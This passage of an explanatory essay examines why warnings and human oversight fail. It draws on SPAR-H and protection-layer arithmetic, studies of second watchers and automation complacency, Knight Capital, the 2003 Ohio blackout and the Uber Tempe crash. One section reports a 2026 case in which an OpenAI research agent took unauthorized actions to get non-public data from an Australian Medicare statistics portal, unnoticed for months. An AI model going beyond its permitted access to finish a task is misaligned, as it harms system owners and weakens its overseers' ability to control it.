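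Adding the poor display brings the combined multiplier to 200 and the "probability" to 2, which is impossible. When three or more factors make matters worse, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction. If M is the combined multiplier, the chance of error in diagnosis is

0.01M ÷ (0.01(M − 1) + 1).

For M = 200, this comes to about 67 percent, though the second digit is not reliable. Conditions that the plant's designers and managers largely control can raise the same crew's error rate from 1 percent to more than half.

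### How much credit an operator gets

Chemical companies often use layer of protection analysis to decide whether a hazard has enough safeguards. The analyst starts with how often a dangerous event begins, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each independent safeguard will fail when needed.

A hypothetical reactor vessel loses its cooling once every ten years. Its relief valve fails to prevent a rupture one time in 100, so with the valve alone the vessel would rupture about once every 1,000 years. If the analyst also assumes that an operator responding to an alarm will fail one time in ten, the vessel would rupture about once every 10,000 years. If the company's target is no more than one rupture every 10,000 years, it meets that target only by counting on the operator's response. Otherwise, it would have to add another safeguard.

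Analysts therefore attach conditions to the credit. The operator has to be present whenever the hazard can arise, with a defined response and enough time to complete it. The alarm also has to be independent of the fault that caused the hazard. If the cooling stopped because a temperature sensor gave a false low reading, an alarm that uses the same sensor won't sound. Two alarms for the same operator usually count as one credit, since an operator who has left the room will miss both.

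Even when an alarm meets the conditions, analysts usually credit it with no more than about a tenfold reduction in risk, the same limit that HSE sets for ordinary alarms. One reason is that these alarms usually run through the plant's ordinary control system, which is not built to the standard of a safety instrumented system.

Human error is the other reason. SPAR-H's starting error rate for diagnosis is 1 in 100, but barely adequate time alone raises it to 1 in 10. With so little time, a hundredfold credit would be too generous even before counting any failure of the sensor or the alarm. Kelly and Boring put average human performance at between 1 error in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and warn that regulators may be tempted to push the estimates unrealistically low.

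The cap is a convention, and a crew with an hour to spare and a well-rehearsed response may reduce the risk by more than tenfold. A tenfold credit can also be much too high. The illustrative chain, with its 59 percent success rate, would reduce the risk by a factor of only about two and a half.

### Whether a second watcher solves the problem

One option is to put two people on watch. If one misses the warning, the other may catch it, as pilots and surgeons' assistants sometimes do.

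The arithmetic supports this reply. In the illustrative chain, one watcher who receives a warning fails to deal with it 34 percent of the time. If a second watcher is equally good and entirely independent, both fail only 12 percent of the time. Including detection and delivery, adding the second watcher raises the chain's success rate from 59 to 80 percent, a bigger improvement than perfecting any single link would bring.

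Two people's errors are independent only if a mistake by one leaves the other's chance of a mistake unchanged. People who share a room usually look at the same screen and have the same training. They may also go to lunch together, or each may assume that the other is watching. Swain and Guttmann's method has five levels of dependence, with a formula for each. In the table below, N is the second watcher's ordinary chance of failing, here 34 percent, and the last column applies the formulas to the illustrative chain.

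| Dependence | Formula for the second watcher's chance of failing if the first has failed | Result | Whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 34% | 80% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 38% | 79% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 44% | 77% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 67% | 69% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 59% |

In an exercise in Kelly and Boring's course, the analysts assume moderate dependence between a supervisor who reads out an emergency procedure and the operator who carries it out. The second person would still be well worth having at that level, but would add no protection if the dependence were complete.

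The four people who dismissed the radiation alarm in 1992 were close to complete dependence because they all accepted the same wrong explanation. Kelly and Boring describe another radiotherapy error, from November 1991, in which a second person both failed and succeeded within minutes. A physicist picked up the wrong patient's chart and programmed the treatment machine from it. He and a resident physician then checked the machine's printout against the same chart, so the two matched.

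As the treatment began, an observer asked how long it would take. The resident said about a minute and a half, but the physicist said more than 400 seconds. Because of the disagreement, the resident went back to the chart and found the mistake. The patient's lips received an unintended dose of radiation, but the clinic had seen no ill effects by the time investigators visited. The resident's earlier check against the chart had missed the error, and he discovered it because of what he already knew about the patient's treatment.

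Experimental evidence also suggests that a second watcher does not necessarily help. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid had failed to announce, and as likely to follow the aid when it was wrong. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

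In the study, 144 students flew a simple simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 two-person crews. They had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response, but it stayed silent for six of them and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. In the crews, both members had to monitor the instruments, but only the pilot could press the buttons, and the copilot also had to work through a sheet of multiplication problems.

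Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, with no significant difference between crews and individuals. If two crew members had each missed events independently at that rate, the crew would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews, the experiment should have been able to detect a benefit that large. Participants also followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Teaching them about these errors in advance reduced how many wrong instructions they followed, but not how many events they missed.

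This is weaker evidence about alarms than it may seem, because no alarm came for the missed events. The experiment tested whether two people are better than one at catching what the automation overlooks. The participants were also students with arithmetic to do, not a trained control room crew. Still, people seem to put in less effort when others share the job. The result fits an older finding that Skitka cites, in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone.

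A plant that wants a second watcher to catch what the first one misses should therefore give that person different information and duties. Someone in another building with a separate sensor may be more useful than a second person at the same console. If alarms go unheard because the basement is locked at night, two caretakers who both go home at six will miss the same ones.

### Warnings as a supplement

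The industrial engineers Mark Lehto and Gavriel Salvendy argued in 1995 that workplace warnings supplement but do not replace other safety measures, such as good product design, the selection and training of employees, job design, supervision, and written procedures and checklists. They also discussed situations in which warnings are useful.

Lehto also had evidence that a warning in plain view may achieve very little. Purdue News' *Effectiveness of warnings may depend on user, expert says* (1997) describes a study in which only one of 54 people followed a glue label's instruction to ventilate the room, even though the glue smelled foul. Lehto explained that people are likely to disregard a warning when they see some benefit in doing so, such as finishing a job. A control room alarm is very different from a glue label, and operators train for years. But an operator whose employer wants the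 plant to keep running may also see a benefit in deciding that an alarm can wait.

Most of the measures Lehto and Salvendy list would strengthen part of the response chain. For example, training helps an operator understand an alarm, and a checklist makes it harder to skip a step in the response. Of the measures listed, only good design can remove the hazard so that nobody has to respond.

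## Warnings that reach no reader

The people who ignored the glue label could at least have read it. With many warnings, a sensor or program detects the fault and produces a message, but no one receives it in time to act. Training and clear wording make no difference in such cases, because they help only someone who has the message.

### Four reasons nobody receives a warning

Suppose the boiler in the apartment block can send messages about its own faults. Nobody may be responsible for reading them. If the boiler emails all five members of the residents' committee, each may assume that another will call an engineer. The messages may go somewhere nobody looks, such as the mailbox of a caretaker who retired last year. They may look so routine that the caretaker files them with the daily gas readings. Or the alarm system itself may have failed without anyone noticing, because a burned-out warning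 lamp looks the same as the unlit lamp on a healthy boiler.

These faults need different repairs. The committee can appoint one member to read the emails, but someone must still replace the burned-out lamp and redirect the warnings that go to the retired caretaker's mailbox. Real cases often combine several faults.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

For about 45 minutes on the morning of August 1, 2012, a program at the American stockbroker Knight Capital bought and sold shares that nobody had asked for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) puts the loss at more than $460 million. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC press release, 2013).

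The program, SMARS, was an order router that took a customer's order, which Knight called a parent order, and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges to fill it. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had once counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders without limit if anything switched it on.

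In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Reusing the flag would have been harmless if Knight had deleted Power Peg from every server, as it had intended. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

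When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. From 212 customer orders, it produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 per order. In Leveson's scheme, this was a command that lasted too long. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the router did not receive that information.

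Some customers had sent flagged orders for trading before the official opening. From about 8:01 a.m., these orders triggered automatic emails that identified SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees had received 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to work out what was wrong.

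The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the episode by including the emails in its monitoring. This is plausible but not certain, because the emails did not mention that one server was running old code, and "disabled" sounds reassuring when it describes a function that nobody had used for nine years. Still, a competent engineer who saw a stream of errors from the router on the first morning of its new program would have had good reason to investigate, and almost an hour and a half to do it. It would have been simpler to have a second technician check the servers the week before.

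Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that mixed trades from several sources, including trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The mix meant staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring tool produced no automatic alerts and did not display the account's $2 million limit, so a viewer had to know the figure already. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

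The technology team then guessed wrong and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. The emails contained the name of the function at fault, so someone who had read them might well have avoided this mistake. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, so even reading the emails late could have saved a great deal of money.

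### FirstEnergy's silent alarms

Knight's system sent messages that nobody read. In Ohio on August 14, 2003, the operators did not realize that their alarms had stopped coming. That afternoon's blackout affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

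The trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. Its control room relied on a computer system that collected measurements from the network and raised an alarm when, for example, a line disconnected or a voltage fell too low. Nobody can follow thousands of readings at once, so the operators used the alarms to spot the ones that mattered.

The last valid alarm arrived at 2:14 p.m. Soon afterwards, the alarm program got stuck processing an event, and new data piled up until the memory set aside for it overflowed. No more alarms appeared on the screens or in the alarm log. Most of the system kept collecting accurate measurements, which the operators could have found by searching through one display after another.

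They had no obvious reason to search. Unlike a track circuit, an ordinary alarm display is not fail-safe, because it is empty both when nothing is wrong and when the alarm program has stopped. An empty display had been fairly good evidence that the network was healthy until 2:14, when the alarm program stopped. The display looked the same afterward, and FirstEnergy had no device to report that the alarm system itself had failed.

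At 2:27 a major line, Star–South Canton, disconnected and then reconnected automatically. AEP, the neighboring company that controlled the other end, called FirstEnergy about it at 2:32. Because FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for the event, the operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant.

There were other clues. Callers mentioned failed computer terminals at outlying sites. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took up to 59 seconds. The pens on the control room's paper charts kept drawing a flat line at the last value they had received, and investigators found no indication that any operator noticed.

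The system automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff when the outlying terminals failed, when the main alarm server failed at 2:41, and when its backup failed at 2:54. The alarm program had moved to the backup still stalled. The staff restarted the main server by 3:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The task force found no indication that the computer staff told the control room about the work or checked with the operators that alarms were coming through again. The computer staff first heard about the missing alarms at 3:42, when an operator told them.

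By then the operators had worked without alarms for almost an hour and a half. In the last 37 minutes, three high-voltage lines had touched overgrown trees and disconnected, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41. One operator's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 2:14, but investigators could not establish whether the operator wrote it then or added it later. Nothing indicates that the operator told colleagues at the time.

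The Midwest ISO, a regional coordinator, was still receiving accurate data from FirstEnergy's network. Its computers showed that circuit breakers had opened, but staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. They discovered the 3:05 failure that evening, when they went through the log.

Working alarms would have given the operators a real chance to prevent the blackout. An hour passed between the first of the three line failures and the loss of the Sammis–Star line at 4:05, when the wider collapse began. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators found that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area. That would have meant cutting off customers on a hot afternoon, and the operators might not have done it in time even with every alarm working. The task force also found that FirstEnergy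 did not adequately understand its own network.

In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the industry's reliability council, attributes the blackout to decisions, actions and failures to act by people and organizations, rather than to "inanimate events" such as a failed alarm processor. FirstEnergy's history supports this view. Its alarm program had failed before, though in different ways, and the company had already decided to replace the whole system, so it had good reason to want a warning if the program failed again.

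### The Medicare statistics portal

On June 18, 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, obtained non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that publishes figures on the country's public health insurance. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions by itself. This one was an internal research model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the incident as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

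The agent was looking for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to a summary of press reports in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It had trouble finding the figures and took actions that OpenAI had not authorized. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the access and its handling of the response.

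In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when. The table combines that chronology with dates from Bot Mutiny. Dates and times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent obtains non-public data | Nobody, as far as the public record shows |
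| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the access | OpenAI's security team |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Still only OpenAI |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | The cybersecurity team |
| September 14 | The team begins checking the report | Other technology executives at the agency |
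| September 15 | The team confirms a vulnerability | The Australian Signals Directorate, a national security agency |
| About September 19 | News of the incident reaches the top of government | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the access occurred on June 18, but the released documents give the date as June 19. Time zones probably explain the difference, since it was still June 18 in the United States.

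Much of the public criticism concerned the email, which OpenAI had sent to a public mailbox that Services Australia reportedly checked once a day. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Albanese as calling this form of notification "unacceptable". In OpenAI's defense, the agency had set up the mailbox to receive tips about security problems. The email waited there for 35.5 hours, longer than a daily check should allow. If the team had checked on September 10, at the same hour it found the email a day later, it would have found it within twelve hours of its arrival.

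But having someone watch the mailbox day and night would have saved only a day and a half of the about 92 days between the access and the prime minister's office learning of it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the access and another 29 to send the email. After the cybersecurity team opened the email, the news took roughly another week to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI had records of what the agent did, so it could in principle have known in June. It found the access only when it reviewed past activity after an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July. That review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, far more than any staff could read. As of early October, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders could not check whether any monitoring software had flagged the run when it happened.

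Services Australia could also have noticed the access on its own server, but apparently did not. SBS News' *Jane Hume says 'we're missing the point' on OpenAI Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Hume, the deputy leader of the opposition Liberal Party, found this alarming. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

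Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had learned that it was better to notify people with partial information. Even after the wait, its account was not settled. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's later public statement included credentials among the things the model retrieved.

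Several other points remain in dispute:

- Albanese described the incident as a breach, but Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it unclear whether it counted as a hack.
- Albanese stated that the agent wrote data to a government database. OpenAI's account is that it wrote files, and the news site The Record suggested that these may have been chart images that the portal generated routinely.
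- OpenAI maintains that the agent did not access individual records. Nobody had independently confirmed this by early October.
- The government was still considering whether the access broke Australian law.

During the 83 days before OpenAI's email, somebody with worse intentions could have found the vulnerability. An earlier email could have let Services Australia fix it sooner, though it could not have undone the access in June.

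### Named owners and acknowledgement

The simplest remedy is to make a specific person, or a post on a duty roster, responsible for reading and dealing with each kind of warning. Knight's emails went to a group, and the experiments on crews suggest that people tend to put in less effort when others share a job. If one engineer had been responsible for router errors that morning, the first email could have started an investigation at 8:01.

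The FirstEnergy case shows that the people responsible for a warning can do their assigned job and still leave others uninformed. The automatic pages reached computer staff, who began restarting the servers, but nobody seems to have been responsible for telling the operators what they had lost. If the computer staff had called the control room when the backup server failed, the operators would have had 11 minutes' notice before the first of the three lines went down. They could have scanned their displays by hand, which is slow and tiring, and asked AEP and the Midwest ISO to watch the network for them.

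An owner at OpenAI could not have read billions of records, so software would have had to pick out the suspicious runs for the owner to handle. If the software had caught this run, the company might have known within a day or so instead of up to 54 days. Such screening is expensive, at least when done afterward. Information Age reports that by October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using AI models for much of the work.

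An owner may be ill or asleep, so the sender also needs an acknowledgement, a reply confirming that a person has received the message. Without one, the sender should assume that nobody has the message. OpenAI could have phoned the same day to follow up on its email, and would presumably have found that nobody had opened it.

The acknowledgement must come from a person. When WMATA's computer acknowledged minor alarms by itself, it removed the only sign that nobody had responded. Even a person's acknowledgement proves only that someone received the warning. An engineer at Knight could have acknowledged 97 warnings and gone back to preparing for the market opening.

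### Escalation

An escalation rule passes a warning to someone else if nobody acknowledges it within a set time. At Knight, for instance, the system could have alerted the router's engineer at 8:01, a supervisor at 8:11 and the head of trading technology at 8:21, still more than an hour before the market opened.

If a warning goes to a supervisor only when the engineer has not answered it, neither can reasonably assume that the other is handling the problem, as two people watching the same screen might. The supervisor must be reachable by a different route from the engineer, however, because adding people helps little if they are all in the same meeting with their phones off.

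Whoever reads a warning may also need to pass it on to more senior officials. Services Australia's team spent two working days checking OpenAI's report before confirming it, which was reasonable because anyone can write to a public mailbox. But the team could have told national cybersecurity officials on September 11 that it had an unconfirmed report from a major AI company, and sent the results later. The drawback of requiring such early notice is that senior officials would hear about more reports that come to nothing.

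At FirstEnergy, escalation alone would have done little for the alarms, because the stalled program had stopped producing any. It could have helped with AEP's call, however. If operators had been required to tell a supervisor whenever a neighboring utility's report conflicted with their own screens, the call might have exposed the failure at about 2:32, half an hour before the first of the three lines was lost.

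The last person on an escalation list may not answer either, so the designer has to choose whether the system then keeps running or stops after a timeout.

### Heartbeat signals

The remedy for an alarm system that fails silently is a heartbeat, a signal the system sends at regular intervals while it is working. A separate device monitors the signal and raises an alarm if it stops, so the loss of the signal is treated as a fault, as in a track circuit.

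With a heartbeat every minute, FirstEnergy's operators could have learned of the alarm failure by about 2:16, some 50 minutes before the 3:05 line failure and almost two hours before the wider collapse. Of all the measures here, this one would have changed the most in the Ohio control room.

A heartbeat signal would have worked only if it tested whether alarms reached the operators. A signal showing that the server was switched on would have continued for 27 minutes after the alarm program stalled. After the 3:08 restart, even a check that every process was running wrongly suggested that the alarms were working. A better heartbeat sends a harmless test fault into the start of the alarm system and checks that an alarm appears on the operator's screen. Each test should also carry a new number or time, because a repeated value can look like a live signal, as the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts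 did.

The listening device has to be independent of the system it checks. If FirstEnergy had run both on the same server, they could have failed together. The device's alarm also has to go to the operators, since another page to the computer staff would probably have led to another restart.

A heartbeat would not have helped at Knight, where the email system worked, and an automatic one would not have helped at Services Australia, where the mailbox received OpenAI's message. The agency could have tested how quickly its staff responded by occasionally sending a trial email at an awkward hour and timing the reply. This would have shown whether a warning could sit in the mailbox for a day and a half.

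## Why people stop watching automation that usually works

An operator at a working display with a working alarm system can still miss a fault. Researchers use four narrower terms for what people usually call inattention, because a remedy for one kind of lapse may not work for another.

### Four kinds of lapse

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called vigilance decrement. A caretaker who watches a boiler gauge for two hours will probably miss more flickers near the end than at the start, even if they don't trust the boiler.

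Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. It can build up over months. A caretaker who checks the boiler daily in October but only weekly by February may be complacent, depending on how often a sensible person would check it.

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of looking at the other evidence. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow the aid when it is wrong. Students in Skitka's flight simulator study made both kinds of error.

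People are out of the loop when a machine has done a job for so long that they no longer know what is happening or how to do the job themselves. A caretaker in this position may hear the alarm at once, run downstairs, and then not remember how to work the boiler by hand. Shorter shifts would make it easier to keep watching the gauge, but they would not restore that lost knowledge.

### Experiments on watching and taking over

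During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long its radar operators could search for submarines before they started missing them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test, which he published in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in one-second steps, and at rare, irregular moments it jumped twice the usual distance. Participants watched alone for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed roughly 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter in the second. After that, performance declined only slightly.

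From studies like this, Bainbridge (1983) concluded in *Ironies of Automation* that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. This claim is somewhat stronger than the clock test supports, since Mackworth's participants still caught about three-quarters of the jumps in their second hour, though that rate would be poor for a safeguard against hazards.

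In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary on earlier research, Sharpe (2025) argues that no one can sustain perfect vigilance, and points to lapses among military personnel and experienced meditators. But few employers need perfection, so it is more useful for them to know how many signals a particular operator misses on a particular task.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people three jobs in a simple flight simulator. Participants kept a marker on a target and managed the fuel by hand. Automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and participants had to correct any faults it missed. The automation's reliability stayed the same throughout for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

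People whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33 percent of its failures, compared with about 82 percent for people whose automation varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

The participants were able to see the failures, but they missed them when two other jobs needed their attention and they had little reason to check the automation. The experiment probably understates how much checking can decline in real work, because its automation failed far more often than an autopilot does.

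In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied what happens when people have to take over from automation. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. In some conditions the person decided with the program's advice, and in others the program did more of the deciding. The program then failed, and the participants had to continue alone. Those who had been working with automation took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had left everything to the program understood the situation least, although they had taken in the basic facts about as well as anyone else. Keeping some control over the decisions reduced this loss of understanding, which suggests that people understand a process better while they are making choices about it.

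### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the work that automation leaves to people in chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These usually include monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

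Taking over from the automation requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting with few adjustments, and it settles smoothly. Beginners overcorrect, so the process swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge points out that after a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also becomes harder to recall.

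An operator who takes over from automation needs to know what the process is currently doing. In plants that people ran by hand, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. When automation fails suddenly, the operator has no time to prepare. Something has also gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had little practice.

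Better automation makes this worse in one respect, because each improvement removes some of the ordinary failures operators could practice on and leaves the unusual ones. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

People are poor at watching for rare events, so plants use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system stops working. FirstEnergy's operators did not notice when theirs failed, twenty years after Bainbridge raised the problem. Requiring operators to log readings does not guarantee attention, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, operators can hardly check each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

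Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Switching may have been bad for production, but it gave the operators practice and something to do.

Bainbridge's argument shows the direction of these effects but not their size, and companies can offset some of them. She suggests that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or practice on a simulator, although a simulator cannot prepare them for faults that nobody has thought of. She recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, so her argument is strongest for machines that cannot just stop, such as an aircraft in flight.

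In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Strauch, who had retired from the NTSB, concluded that the problems Bainbridge described remained unsolved despite decades of research. The review cites accidents that occurred after Bainbridge wrote, including at least one aviation accident in which a lack of manual practice played a part. It also describes an experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel, in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored automation controlling it.

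Accidents like these show that the problem still exists, but we cannot use them to judge whether automation has made work more dangerous overall, because nobody investigates the flights on which an autopilot prevented a mistake.

### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that calling people complacent implies they should have checked more, which requires a standard for how much checking is enough. People with several things to watch have to divide their time, and it makes sense for them to look least often at the one least likely to need them. Even someone who divides their time perfectly will miss a failure that happens while they are looking elsewhere, so a missed failure does not prove complacency.

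A hypothetical boiler with no alarm shows how this works. The caretaker can discover a failure only by going downstairs. Suppose each check costs $3 of the caretaker's time, the boiler fails once every 100 days (2,400 hours) on average, and each hour that a failure goes unnoticed causes $100 of damage. If the caretaker checks every *T* hours, a failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average. The average cost per hour is

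3/*T* + (1/2,400) × 100 × *T*/2.

The first term is the cost of checking, and the second is the expected damage. More generally, if a check costs *c*, failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and each unnoticed hour costs *D*, the total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* ÷ λ*D*).

For this boiler, the best interval between checks is 12 hours. If the landlord installs a boiler that fails only once every 10,000 days, the best interval becomes 120 hours, or five days. The average time a failure goes unnoticed rises from 6 hours to 60, but the combined cost of checks and damage falls from $12 to $1.20 a day. The caretaker is following the cheapest possible schedule, even though a tenant who has spent two and a half days without heat may well call the caretaker complacent.

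Bainbridge's argument is limited because failures can become so rare that total harm falls even as people become much worse at catching them.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates a standard for monitoring in a flight simulation where automation handles one of several tasks, using a model that assigns a penalty to each pattern of looking. The best pattern did not depend on how reliable the automation was, unlike in the boiler example. When the researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in ways that carried higher penalties. This fits complacency, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse as their trust grew.

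Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied to the broader objection in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments. They attributed complacency to where people direct their attention, not simply to laziness or excessive trust. It arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In their view, complacency and automation bias overlap, and attention is central to both.

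In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey also found that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome this. That is hard to explain if complacency is purely rational, because practice should bring people closer to the best pattern of checking. They add that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, although advance warning did reduce errors of commission in Skitka's experiment.

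The reply explains why people check less, but not how much they should check in a particular job. Moray and Inagaki are right that critics need such a standard before they blame an operator. An engineer deciding whether to rely on the operator has less need to know if the operator's checking is rational, because the caretaker of the reliable boiler takes 60 hours on average to find a failure either way.

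In some jobs, it is fairly obvious how closely a person needs to watch. At 45 mph a car travels 66 feet every second, so a driver responsible for avoiding pedestrians cannot sensibly look away for long.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

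Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with radar, cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification and predicted path | Events in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, outside the car's path | The operator is already looking down |
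| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle, at first stationary, then traveling along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle, at first stationary, then traveling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's path | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software holds back braking for one second and gives no alert |
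| About 1 | | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the wheel |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The speed-control program at Fort Totten similarly lacked memory. Uber's designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though the company trained its operators to expect them.

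When the software finally recognized an emergency, its rules prevented it from braking hard, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 meters per second squared, the software waited for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not tell the operator when this wait began. Afterwards it braked to its permitted limit only if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make an impact less severe.

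The car hit the woman at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the maximum permitted braking, applied instantly 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut this to less than 20 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would probably still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would have made fairly little difference, because the car needed to recognize the danger earlier.

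Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies expected the two sets of radar to interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way of prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and braking began 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided the woman in 17 of the 20 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

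The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the center console. Records showed her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction around the time of the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the console, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash.

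An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity, according to the NTSB. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when the woman was entering the lane next to it. A driver who started braking as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time.

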